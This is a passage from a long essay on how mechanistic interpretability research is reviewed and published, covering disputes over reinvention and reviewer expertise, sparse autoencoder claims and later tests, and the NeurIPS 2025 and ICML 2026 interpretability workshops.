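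His other examples vary in strength. He objects that "contrast-consistent search", a method for detecting dishonest answers, is a form of probing, and that the paper does not engage with the probing literature. A reviewer can identify this sort of omission and an author can fix it. He also argues that explaining a network by a circuit amounts to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which computer scientists know to be very hard. The comparison is interesting, but it doesn't show that anyone had already obtained the circuit results.

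Readers of the post disagreed about how serious the problem was. One said Redwood's causal scrubbing was another example because it resembled earlier work on causal abstraction by Geiger, Icard and Potts. Another thought Casper was right that the field should pay attention to program synthesis but that "reinventing" was far too strong a word. A third valued reinvention and thought Casper had caricatured the case for it. A fourth argued that groups in any field use different names for similar things, and that Casper needed to show a specific result that someone had claimed as new but that was already in another paper.

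Casper, who posts as scasper, replied that reframing can be productive but that the separate vocabulary for superposition had caused "generational confusion and insularity". He gives good evidence of missing citations but weaker evidence that researchers wasted effort repeating experiments. Two papers can share a concept but involve different technical work.

### What would show that reviewers lack expertise

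The claim that reviewers don't know mechanistic interpretability also rests mostly on testimony, some of it from conference organizers. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs in 2025, and its program chairs write that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that less experienced people will handle a paper. They recruited more area chairs than usual from self-nominations, so more were new to the job. But their account is about the whole conference, and they give no figures for interpretability.

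A very specialized paper shows how unfamiliarity could affect a review. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a single attention head in GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the word's score. In the sentence about the store, for instance, it would lower the score of "Mary". A reviewer new to the field might see a long study of one head out of 144 in an outdated model, while a reviewer who knew the indirect object identification (IOI) paper would see a possible explanation for its negative name movers. The October 2023 preprint is marked only as under review, with no venue named, so we cannot tell from it which view its reviewers took.

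Public reviews provide some direct evidence, but it is hard to interpret. ICLR reviewers who choose level 4, a fairly high confidence rating, still accept that it is "unlikely, but not impossible" that they failed to understand part of the submission or don't know some related work (Pangram reproduces the wording with a set of reviews). A modest expert may also choose a lower rating than an overconfident newcomer.

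We also cannot tell from disagreements about scores which reviewers were ignorant of the field. Alice Rigg skimmed about 4,000 titles of submissions to ICLR 2025 and listed those relevant to interpretability. One submission on the list had scores of 8, 3, 5, 5 and 6, and another had 6, 8, 3 and 8. On ICLR's scale that year, an 8 meant accept and a 3 meant reject. The NeurIPS experiments found plenty of disagreement across machine learning as a whole, so splits like these do not by themselves show that interpretability fares worse. Showing that would require comparing its score spreads with those of other topics, for papers with similar averages.

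The text of a review is more informative than its scores, though common requests can be ambiguous too. A reviewer who asks for a benchmark may not realize that there is no ground truth for a language model's internals, or may have noticed that the authors could have compared their method with a simpler one. A request for larger models may be a reflex or a sensible question about whether a circuit in GPT-2 small exists in other models. Harsh reviews can also be well informed, like the one that pointed out the loose definition in the IOI paper.

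Nobody seems to have measured reviewer expertise in this field. Reviews are anonymous, so outsiders can't do it from the public record, but conference organizers could. They could count how many reviewers of interpretability papers had published on the subject, in either community, and compare their reviews with those of the others. Checking which group more often raised problems that later papers confirmed would be even more useful.

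### Bowers on papers that refute a claim

Jeff Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, thinks reviewers judge critical work by the wrong standard, however well they know the subject. In a blog post prompted by a rejection from ICML, he argues that most machine learning reviewers and editors misunderstand the role of falsification in science. When a paper shows that a published claim is wrong, he says, they accept the finding but ask for a solution to the problem as well. Bowers studies how neural networks compare with human minds, so his experience is only indirect evidence about how mechanistic interpretability papers are reviewed.

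The rejected paper examined when certain generative models can and cannot combine familiar elements in new ways. One reviewer acknowledged the reply and additional experiments but did not change the recommendation, because the paper offered no method or suggestion for overcoming the problem. Bowers quotes similar comments on other papers from his group. An ICLR reviewer wanted mechanisms that would make image classifiers rely more on shape, a NeurIPS reviewer noted the lack of a more humanlike model, and *PLOS Computational Biology* asked for a model that would explain the human behavior.

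Bowers compares this to the bias against negative results in psychology, which contributed to that field's replication crisis. If conferences mainly publish successes, readers will overestimate what networks can do. He thinks a failure should be published only if the original claim is important and the new result undermines the conclusion researchers drew from it. But he thinks authors should not have to rule out every model someone might build in the future.

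The argument about falsification is sound, but the quotations only partly support Bowers's account of reviewers. In the decision as he quotes it, the ICML editor said that a method for overcoming the failures was "not necessary for acceptance" and asked for a more thorough investigation. That could be a fair objection to an empirical paper, and readers of the post can't tell how thorough the paper was. Bowers also selected the excerpts from his own group's rejections. He says the group occasionally wins the argument but doesn't say how often, or how its critical papers fare compared with its other submissions.

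BlackboxNLP's organizers share part of Bowers's concern. In their 2026 *Call for Papers*, they write that incremental work testing the scope of earlier findings is "typically challenging to publish", and they introduce a special track for it. Authors have up to six pages to reproduce an established interpretability result and add, for example, a random baseline, a measure of effect size, or a test on another model. Review is double-blind, and papers don't need to propose a new method. In a related BlackboxNLP challenge, which also doesn't require a new method, participants check published language-processing results against simple baselines and identify which components of a method matter.

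## Sparse autoencoders: claims made outside review and tests published at conferences

In autumn 2023, two teams reported that sparse autoencoders can break a language model's activations into interpretable features. Anthropic published its paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, while the other team's paper went through review at ICLR. By February 2025, other papers were testing whether these features are basic units, whether they are useful, and whether the usual scores for them are informative.

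### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition, which could explain why one neuron in Anthropic's small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They search for a network's features without any labels:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and save the activations *x* from one layer.
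2. For each activation, an encoder computes a coefficient $c_i$ for every item in a dictionary and replaces negative values with zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each item's direction $d_i$ by its coefficient and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat x$.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce a loss with two terms.

Leaving out constants, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i c_i, \qquad \hat x = \sum_i c_i d_i$$

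The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, so only a few items describe each activation. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

In a made-up example, each activation is a pair of numbers and the dictionary has three items: "French" at (1, 0), "wine" at (0, 1) and "French wine" at (0.6, 0.8). The activation on the word "Bordeaux" is (3, 4), and λ is 0.1.

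| Coefficients for French, wine, French wine | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The loss favors the combined item, even if the network keeps "French" and "wine" apart. It also favors a coefficient slightly below the accurate one. A low loss therefore shows that a dictionary describes the activations compactly, but not that the network uses the same items.

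Later versions control sparsity in other ways. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, proposes using autoencoders that keep only a fixed number *k* of coefficients for each activation.

### Two papers with the same idea

The approach began in a forum report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, outside both conferences and companies' websites. GreaterWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* dates the report to 13 December 2022. Sharkey then worked on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which was posted as a preprint on 15 September 2023 and last revised on 4 October. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) on the day of that revision. *Towards Monosemanticity* calls the other project a parallel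 investigation and credits Sharkey's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | One-layer models trained for the study | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which are public |
| Where they looked | The layer's 512 neurons | Mainly the residual stream |
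| Training data for the autoencoders | 8 billion activations | 5 to 50 million activations |
| Main comparisons | Neurons, and a model with shuffled weights | Neurons or other standard axes, random directions, and two older statistical methods |
| What the reconstruction loses | 21% of the layer's contribution to prediction | Perplexity rises from 25 to 40 in one layer of Pythia-70M |

(Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

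Bricken and colleagues examined a few features closely. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The autoencoder was trained only on the model's activations, so the feature's effect on the model's predictions was independent evidence that the model used it.

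"Towards Monosemanticity" concedes that the features it examines in detail were chosen because they were easy to analyze. To see how typical they were, co-author Adam Jermyn rated a random selection of features and neurons without knowing which was which. On a scale up to 14, the median neuron scored 0 and the median feature 12. The sample had only 162 features and neurons, and Jermyn worked on the project, but a second test with a language model in place of the rater also favored the features. Given only a description of each feature or neuron, Claude identified which tokens it promoted with 74% accuracy for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

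Neurons are a rather weak baseline, since the reason for building the autoencoder was that they are hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with more alternatives, including principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), two standard ways of finding directions in data. They used an automated score:

1. GPT-4 reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description.
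2. GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other passages.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

By this measure, the autoencoder's features clearly beat the alternatives in early layers of Pythia-70M, did about as well as ICA in layer 4, and had almost no advantage in the final layer. In the comments on a forum post about the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, one of its authors says that ICA had 10 to 50 times fewer examples than the autoencoders. He doubts that more examples would have helped much, because ICA can't learn more directions than there are dimensions, but he allows that ICA might have beaten their baseline with more data.

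The features scored better than the baselines, but that didn't mean most of them had good descriptions. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features in one dictionary, in arbitrary order, with scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The second feature was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", and its negative score means that, if anything, it did the opposite of what the description predicted.

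"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" also tested whether the features matter for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". Patching a few features in the middle of Pythia-410M restored much of the model's normal behavior on altered prompts, and PCA needed more directions for the same effect. Sparser dictionaries needed fewer features but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

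### What review added

The conference version appears in ICLR's proceedings as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), with the same five authors in a different order. The paper was a poster at ICLR and had also appeared at a NeurIPS workshop on attributing model behavior.

Reviewers probably didn't prompt one change to the abstract. In an early version of the preprint's abstract, the authors promised "precise model editing", such as removing a model's ability to predict pronouns. In the ICLR abstract, they instead claim to locate the features responsible for indirect object identification more finely than earlier methods could. The preprint of 4 October already had the new wording, which was almost certainly too early for reviewers to have prompted it, since ICLR's reviews had come out in November the year before. The abstract then stayed the same through review. Reviewers may still have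 improved the experiments or the main text, but the authors don't seem to have publicly credited them with a particular change.

Both papers became standard references, and researchers often cite them together. Formal publication seems to have made little difference. Some researchers cite the conference paper under Huben's name, while others still cite the preprint under Cunningham's, as *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) does two years after ICLR published the paper. This splits the citations between two names, so a simple comparison of citation counts with Anthropic's paper is unreliable. Readers also can't tell from a reference list which of the papers have passed review.

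### Are the items basic units?

When Bricken and colleagues trained larger dictionaries, features split into more specific ones. A dictionary of 512 items had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. A dictionary of 4,096 items had three: one mostly for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarize more coarsely.

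Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used two new techniques to test the stronger idea that autoencoders can find a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. Stitching, which combines autoencoders of different sizes, showed that smaller ones miss features. The other technique was a meta-autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on another autoencoder's dictionary instead of on a language model's activations. If dictionary items were basic units, the meta-autoencoder should find nothing simpler inside them. Leask and colleagues found that items in a large dictionary often break down into combinations of items from a smaller one.

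In the made-up example, a meta-autoencoder could rewrite "French wine" as 0.6 times "French" plus 0.8 times "wine". The combined item lowered the penalty but contained nothing new. A larger dictionary may therefore contain compounds rather than simply show the same features in more detail. Leask and colleagues suggest either choosing the dictionary size to suit the task or looking for basic units by another method, but they do not conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless.

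Both 2023 papers contained signs of this. Bricken and colleagues were surprised to find over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, and considered whether the sparsity penalty was creating compound features. They thought the model probably did represent some of these combinations separately, since this would let it make sharper predictions. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues reported a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no clearly best setting. They took this as some evidence against a single correct way of dividing up the activations. Leask and colleagues tested these doubts directly in a paper published at ICLR in 2025.

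The question is still open partly because researchers don't agree on how to recognize a basic unit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a framework of "atomic interpretable units" and, according to its full title, uses it to find features with several hidden meanings and features that duplicate one another.

### Steering against simple baselines

Features might be useful even if they are not basic units. One proposed use is steering, where researchers add a feature's direction to a model's activations to push its answers towards a concept. *AxBench* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders with other methods at steering and at detecting concepts. Its subtitle summarizes the result as "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders".

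A poor steering result may mean that the dictionary contains no direction that produces the concept, or that it contains one the researchers didn't choose. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) argues that selection matters a great deal, because a feature that responds to a concept in the text doesn't necessarily make the model produce it. For example, a feature might be active whenever the text mentions wine but have little effect on whether the model then writes about wine.

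The paper measures the difference with two scores. Both begin with the tokens that a feature's direction would favor most if the model turned it straight into output:

- The *input score* measures how well these tokens match the text on which the feature is active.
- The *output score* measures how well they match what the model writes when researchers strengthen the feature.

Features with high output scores were much better for steering than those with high input scores, which were fairly ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Researchers who pick features by the text that activates them will therefore often pick ones that steer poorly. The experiments covered only the Gemma 2 models, residual stream features, and steering with one feature at a time, so they don't show how well a combination of features would do.

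Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited the AxBench benchmark in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, which learns from labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders then performed almost as well as LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning a model by training a small number of added weights. Contrary to an earlier study, they also found that successful steering may not require very sparse dictionaries.

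This is good evidence that the dictionaries contain useful steering directions and that the 2025 comparison understated what they can do. But much of the method's appeal was that it needed no labels. Researchers who need labelled examples to find the right feature could also use them to fine-tune the model or to compute a direction from the difference between the two sets of activations. The rebuttal narrows the performance gap but doesn't show that steering with an autoencoder is easier.

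Feature splitting may be another reason selection is hard. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested the usual practice of selecting the features whose activity best tracks the desired behavior. Across several tasks and steering methods, the features with the highest scores were not the best choice. Features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behavior tended to steer about equally well, which suggests the dictionary had split one concept across several features. Including these neighbors could therefore improve selection.

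### Probing and the choice of test

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines probing when data is scarce or noisy, or when the test examples differ systematically from the training examples. Sparse autoencoders have a plausible advantage in these settings. An ordinary probe has to find a direction among thousands of dimensions, while a probe built on autoencoder features could pick a few features from an existing dictionary and so might need fewer labelled examples.

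The paper's results for individual tasks show how much such a comparison depends on the tasks. Nearly all the scores on one task are a perfect 1.000, so scores on it don't help distinguish a good method from a mediocre one. Scores on another range from 0.551 to 0.856. Averaging over many tasks like the first would make almost any two methods look equal.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues evaluate sparse autoencoders on eight measures because, they write, most earlier work judged progress by proxies whose practical relevance was unclear. Developers had mostly measured how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations and how few features it used to do so, which are the two quantities in its training loss. Doing well on both is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't show whether the features are useful for steering, probing or understanding a circuit.

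### Autoencoders trained on random networks

The automated interpretability score seemed to measure something closer to understanding. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested the score by training autoencoders on networks that had learned little or nothing. Researchers had earlier used the same kind of control on saliency maps.

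They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

| Version | What Heap and colleagues changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Randomized, including embeddings | Replaced all weights with random numbers of similar size |
| Randomized, excluding embeddings | Did the same, but kept the learned vectors for the tokens |
| Untrained | Used the model as it was before any training |
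| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred |

The test used a random sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

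In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Measures of the autoencoders' accuracy in reconstructing activations also differed more clearly between the control and the rest than between trained and randomized models.

In most of these random networks, a word still has the same starting vector every time it occurs, and the network passes some of that pattern on. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction that is active only on the word "file". A language model will describe that direction correctly and then predict its activity almost perfectly. The description is true of the text, but the network has computed nothing of interest. In the control, "file" has a different vector each time, so there is no such pattern to find.

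Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomized models when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. They used entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature active only on "file" and 2 bits for one active equally on four different tokens. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as expected if the features become more abstract, but tended to stay low in randomized models. The usual score, a kind of metric Olah and Jermyn had warned about, did not reflect this difference.

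Anthropic's 2023 paper contains a partial answer to this result. Bricken and colleagues had shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on it. The autoencoder found many features for single tokens, such as "file", and others the team couldn't interpret. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would. Heap and colleagues explain the difference between the two results by model size. Their random networks also scored relatively low when the models were small, and the gap between random and trained networks narrowed as the models grew.

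They also discuss the study of chess models that found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They think language differs from board games because a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare in text, and an autoencoder can use that rarity even when the network is random. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. The explanation is plausible, but they present their account of why random networks score so well as speculation supported by toy models.

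The results on random networks don't undermine Anthropic's best evidence. Researchers can test whether removing an "Arabic" feature makes a trained model worse at Arabic, but they can't do this with a random network because its predictions are already useless. Heap and colleagues refute the inference that an autoencoder with a high average score has recovered learned computations. They first called their paper "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", which invited a broader reading. Their newer title identifies the metrics as the problem, and in the abstract they call the metrics "useful but insufficient". They recommend random networks as a routine baseline, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also examines whether autoencoders beat random baselines.

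### Who ran the tests

Conferences do not seem to have forced a reluctant field to test its method. The criticism does not seem to have come mainly from outsiders, and researchers ran some baselines before conference review or without it. Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with random directions and two statistical methods before ICLR's reviewers could have asked them to, and Anthropic ran its shuffled-weights control for a paper it never submitted to a conference.

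Several of the critics had also helped build or promote the method. Sharkey co-wrote the 2022 forum report and the 2023 paper, and also the Leask paper, which casts doubt on one of the main hopes for the method. Nanda, who co-wrote the Leask paper and *SAEBench*, had replicated Anthropic's results in 2023 and released two autoencoders. The random-network test came from a team at the University of Bristol, two of whose members, Tim Lawson and Lucy Farnik, had published their own variants of the autoencoder. *AxBench* is the clearest case of a test from a competing group. Its first author, Zhengxuan Wu, had led the Stanford reply in the dispute over patching.

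The dates are harder to interpret. *AxBench* and the random-network paper came out in January 2025, and the papers on basic units and probing in February, about 16 months after Anthropic's paper. Preprints often cluster around conference deadlines and decisions, so the timing could reflect the conference calendar as much as a change in researchers' views. Authors also know that reviewers will ask for baselines and may include them before submitting, and comparing drafts would not reveal this influence.

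In 2025, ICLR accepted both the Leask paper, which questions what autoencoders find, and Gao and colleagues' paper on making them larger and better. The critique was a poster and the improvement was an oral presentation, the reverse of what happened with fact editing at NeurIPS. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, separates three questions that the 2023 papers tended to treat together: whether autoencoders recover a model's features, whether people can interpret the results, and whether autoencoders are useful.

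## The second workshop: NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego

The second mechanistic interpretability workshop took place on 7 December 2025 at NeurIPS in San Diego. For the first workshop, in Vienna, the organizers had put originality first among their criteria. For San Diego, they explicitly invited replications and critiques, welcomed inconclusive results, and said they would reject papers that hid serious limitations.

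### Organizers, speakers and size

The workshop received 320 submissions. Over 600 people attended, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third edition. The first edition, in Vienna, received more than 140 submissions, according to the workshop's website. Its organizers accepted 93 papers, or about two in three, a far higher share than in ICML's main track that year.

Five of the seven Vienna organizers returned: Fazl Barez, Lawrence Chan, Atticus Geiger, Neel Nanda and Kayo Yin. Six researchers joined them: Julius Adebayo of the company Guide Labs, Andy Arditi of Northeastern University, Stefan Heimersheim of the research organization FAR.AI, Andrew Lee of Harvard, Anna Soligo of Imperial College, and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard and Google DeepMind. The official NeurIPS program also lists Sarah Wiegreffe, who co-wrote the paper on the four meanings of "mechanistic". The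 workshop's website omits her but also lists Jemima Jones and Matthew Wearden.

The keynote talks were Olah's *Reflections on Interpretability* (2025), *Towards a Pareto Frontier of Interpretability* (2025) by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, and *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) by Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of the research organization Transluce. Olah spoke remotely, as he had in Vienna.

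The organizers don't seem to have explained why more than 16 months passed between the two workshops. NeurIPS doesn't guarantee a workshop series a place. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025*, its workshop chairs, Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou, told applicants that belonging to a series "neither helps nor hinders". Researchers in the field met elsewhere in the meantime. Nanda and Geiger sat on a panel at a related NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and Kim and Schwettmann spoke at an ICML interpretability workshop in 2025.

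### The two calls compared

In the first announcement on 13 July from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), Nanda invited papers that "convincingly argue for why they further the field". The day before the 22 August deadline, the organizers highlighted other terms of the call in an email, *Reminder* (2025).

| | Vienna, 2024 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | Originality and novelty, technical strength, relevance | A convincing argument that the paper furthers the field |
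| Replications | Not named | Invited, if rigorous |
| Critiques | Not named as a type of paper, but the topics included past mistakes and undiscovered illusions | Invited |
| Negative or inconclusive results | Rigorous negative results invited | Inconclusive results welcome if the paper documents its strengths and weaknesses |
| Hidden limitations | Not a stated criterion | Grounds for rejection |
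| Reproducibility | Not a stated criterion | Part of the evaluation; sharing code, models and data encouraged but not required |
| Other contributions | Software, datasets, coding tutorials, explanations of known concepts, position pieces | Tools, datasets, educational materials, position pieces |
| Maximum length | 4 or 8 pages | 4 or 9 pages |

The organizers called this an expanded scope, though much of the list is the same in both years. The general standard changed more. A replication does badly on originality almost by definition, and a reviewer in Vienna who took the criteria literally could have rejected one for that alone. In San Diego, researchers submitting a replication had to argue that others need to know whether the result holds. That case is easy to make for the indirect object identification circuit, which many later papers rely on, and hard to make for a finding that nobody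 uses.

Some emphasis on novelty remained. In the July announcement, Nanda asked for papers "outlining new research". On 5 August, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) promised "an expansive view" of what furthering the field can mean, but a reviewer who believed that only new methods further it could still have given a replication a low score.

The San Diego workshop was more open to inconclusive results than the main conference is under NeurIPS's 2026 guidelines, which require a paper submitted as "Negative Results" to contradict something that many people believe. Suppose a team looks for a known circuit in a second model and finds that half of the attention heads behave as expected, but can't interpret the others. This finding doesn't clearly contradict a common belief, so it would be hard to publish in that category. It is still a reason not to assume that the circuit exists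 in other models, and the workshop's organizers were prepared to publish such findings.

They also didn't specify what kind of evidence counts as progress. They wanted papers that "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". A sparse autoencoder that steers a model well might qualify because it is useful, or fail to qualify because nobody has shown that its features are units the model itself computes with. Some researchers take a pragmatic view and judge a method mainly by whether it helps with a practical task, while others have the more ambitious aim of working out how a network computes. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno built their 2026 program around that debate, but the announcements for San Diego don't mention it.

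### What a reviewer needs in order to apply the rule

The reminder's most unusual sentence is "Works that downplay or omit significant limitations will not be accepted." How well such a rule works depends on whether reviewers can spot the limitations.

The loose task definition in the indirect object identification paper would have been fairly easy to catch. Without running any code, an attentive reader could notice that the definition didn't match the paper's own figures, as an ICLR reviewer did.

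The paper on group operations is harder to judge. Chughtai and colleagues reported how much of the variance in some neurons they couldn't explain, and suggested a cause that later work cast doubt on. Reviewers might disagree about whether they downplayed a serious gap or disclosed its size and offered a reasonable guess.

The rule is weakest when authors are unaware of a limitation. The prize-winning paper on the geometry of concepts lacked random baselines, but nothing suggests that its authors were hiding this. A reviewer would have had to think of the missing baseline before applying the San Diego rule, and could then have asked for it without any rule.

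The rule may have more effect on what authors write before they submit. At most venues, an author who admits testing a circuit on only one sentence template gives reviewers a reason to lower the score. The San Diego organizers said they would welcome such candor even if it left the conclusion open, and that omitting the limitation could get the paper rejected. But authors have an incentive to comply only if they expect reviewers to notice the omission.

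There was also little time to revise a paper. NeurIPS required workshops to announce decisions by 22 September, 31 days after this workshop's deadline. That period was slightly longer than in Vienna but much shorter than at BlackboxNLP in 2026. In their comment on the indirect object identification paper, the ICLR program chairs called for a more critical discussion of limitations, and the conference accepted the paper. Under the San Diego rule as written, a reviewer with the same complaint should have recommended rejection.

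### Reproducibility

The organizers strongly encouraged authors to release code, models and data, and recommended a service for sharing code anonymously during review. Reviewers were supposed to consider reproducibility, but the reminder didn't include rerunning experiments, and someone reading several papers within a month would rarely have time to do that. The four outsiders who reran experiments from *Toy Models of Superposition* did considerably more than a workshop can expect of volunteers.

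Shared code is probably more useful to later critics. The critics of the geometry paper ran its original code, and Stander and colleagues had access to the networks from the paper on group operations. Outsiders could reproduce the measurements in both disputed papers. The disagreement was over what the measurements meant, which a reproducibility score doesn't capture.

Judging papers on reproducibility also puts researchers who study private models at a disadvantage. A team at Anthropic could publish all its code, and outsiders still might not be able to repeat an experiment on Claude because the company doesn't release the model's weights. The organizers encouraged sharing but didn't require it, so such a paper was still eligible, and reviewers had to decide how much to count the missing weights against it.

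### Reviewers from the field

NeurIPS asked workshop applicants to plan for three reviews per paper and no more than three papers per reviewer. For 320 submissions, that means 960 reviews and at least 320 reviewers. These were targets for proposals, and the workshop may not have met them.

The organizers recruited reviewers by asking for volunteers when they opened the call in July, on 5 August, and on the day before the deadline. The August appeal was to anyone who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper. They also asked the first authors of submitted papers to review, but didn't require it. The workshop needed 960 reviews, and would have had exactly that many if every submission had a different first author and each of them had reviewed three papers.

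This way of recruiting should produce better-informed reviewers than a general conference usually has. Someone who has written a paper in the field has probably patched activations or trained a sparse autoencoder, and knows some of the ways these experiments can mislead. The bar is still low, since the volunteer's paper might be a student's single unreviewed preprint. The wording may also have discouraged experts on probing who don't call their work mechanistic interpretability, and who would have been well placed to notice a missing random baseline.

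The reviewers were also less independent. First authors who review are judging papers that may compete with their own for acceptance or a prominent place in the program. Critiques are especially hard to review fairly, because double-blind review hides who wrote them but not whose work they criticize. If a paper argues that sparse autoencoders are no better than a simple baseline, the people best able to check the comparison include those who have spent two years building sparse autoencoders. They may reject the paper because they can tell its autoencoder was badly trained, or just because they dislike the conclusion. An organizer could reduce the risk of bias by assigning one reviewer who uses the criticized method and one who doesn't, though this requires knowing the reviewers well.

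Organizers have conflicts of interest as well. Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues set a minimum standard that organizers should take no part in assessing submissions from their own organizations. In a small field, that rule misses many close ties. Nanda and Geiger, for example, worked at different organizations when they co-wrote the conference version of the paper on interpretability illusions. The workshop may have had stricter rules, since the guidance required every proposal to explain how its organizers would handle conflicts.

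### Did the new terms change anything?

Only the wording of the new terms is well documented. No reviewer or organizer seems to have publicly described rejecting a paper because its authors hid a limitation, and nobody seems to have published a count of the replications, critiques and negative results the workshop accepted.

Authors' own websites describe a few of the accepted papers. In *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a blog post, one researcher lists three papers presented at the workshop:

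- One explains how adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a model) exploit interference between features in superposition.
- Another examines how correlations in the data shape the arrangement of those features, producing patterns such as ordered circles.
- The third introduces ContextBench, a benchmark for methods that generate fluent text to activate a chosen feature or trigger a particular behavior.

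The post doesn't describe any of the three papers as a replication or critique, and all of them could have met the Vienna criteria. But three papers from one researcher are far too few to show what the program as a whole was like.

The prizes or spotlights would show more about what the organizers valued. *Mechinterp Spotlight* (2025) records that the organizers chose a collaboration with Jeremias Ferrao, Matthijs van der Lende and Clement Neo as a spotlight. In Vienna, the top two prizes had gone to a new theory and a new method. If critical papers were better represented among the San Diego spotlights, that would suggest the new terms affected how the organizers ranked papers.

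Even a clear increase in critiques would be hard to attribute to the call. Several prominent tests of sparse autoencoders came out in January and February 2025, at least five months before the organizers explicitly invited critiques. Researchers were already writing more of these papers, and the organizers may have changed the call in response. Reviews of rejected submissions would be better evidence, especially any that recommended rejection because the authors had left out a limitation.

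## The third workshop: ICML 2026 and the rise in AI-written submissions

The third mechanistic interpretability workshop took place at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, seven months after the one in San Diego. It received 801 submissions, and a noticeable share read as though a language model had written them. The program chairs were Iván Arcuschin and two of the San Diego organizers, Andy Arditi and Andrew Lee. All three are specialists, but they report that they often read an abstract three times and still couldn't tell what it claimed. They later ran the submissions and reviews from all three workshops through an AI-text detector.

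### From 143 submissions to 801

The Vienna workshop had received 143 submissions and the San Diego workshop 320. Submissions doubled about every 13 months between the first and second workshops' deadlines, and about every six and a half months between the second and third. The chairs think the field's natural growth and AI tools both contributed, and they don't try to separate their effects.

The submission rules may also have contributed to the rise. The Vienna workshop had turned away papers already accepted by a conference. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS and papers already accepted for ICML's main conference. Anyone with a finished paper could therefore submit it with little extra work.

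Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in Vienna to 24% in Seoul, or from about 13 papers to more than 190. They account for over a quarter of the total increase in submissions. The share of submissions whose first author was also first author of another submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author of six.

One researcher with a coding agent can now run experiments that used to need a small team, so a single author is not a bad sign in itself. But some evidence from a larger conference suggests that many newcomers are submitting work they can't judge. In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, ICLR reports that about 20% of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author on its list of reviewers. Those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of the others, though many were excellent. The same post links to a warning about "slopterpretability"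 from the chairs of COLM, a conference on language models.

### Screening before review

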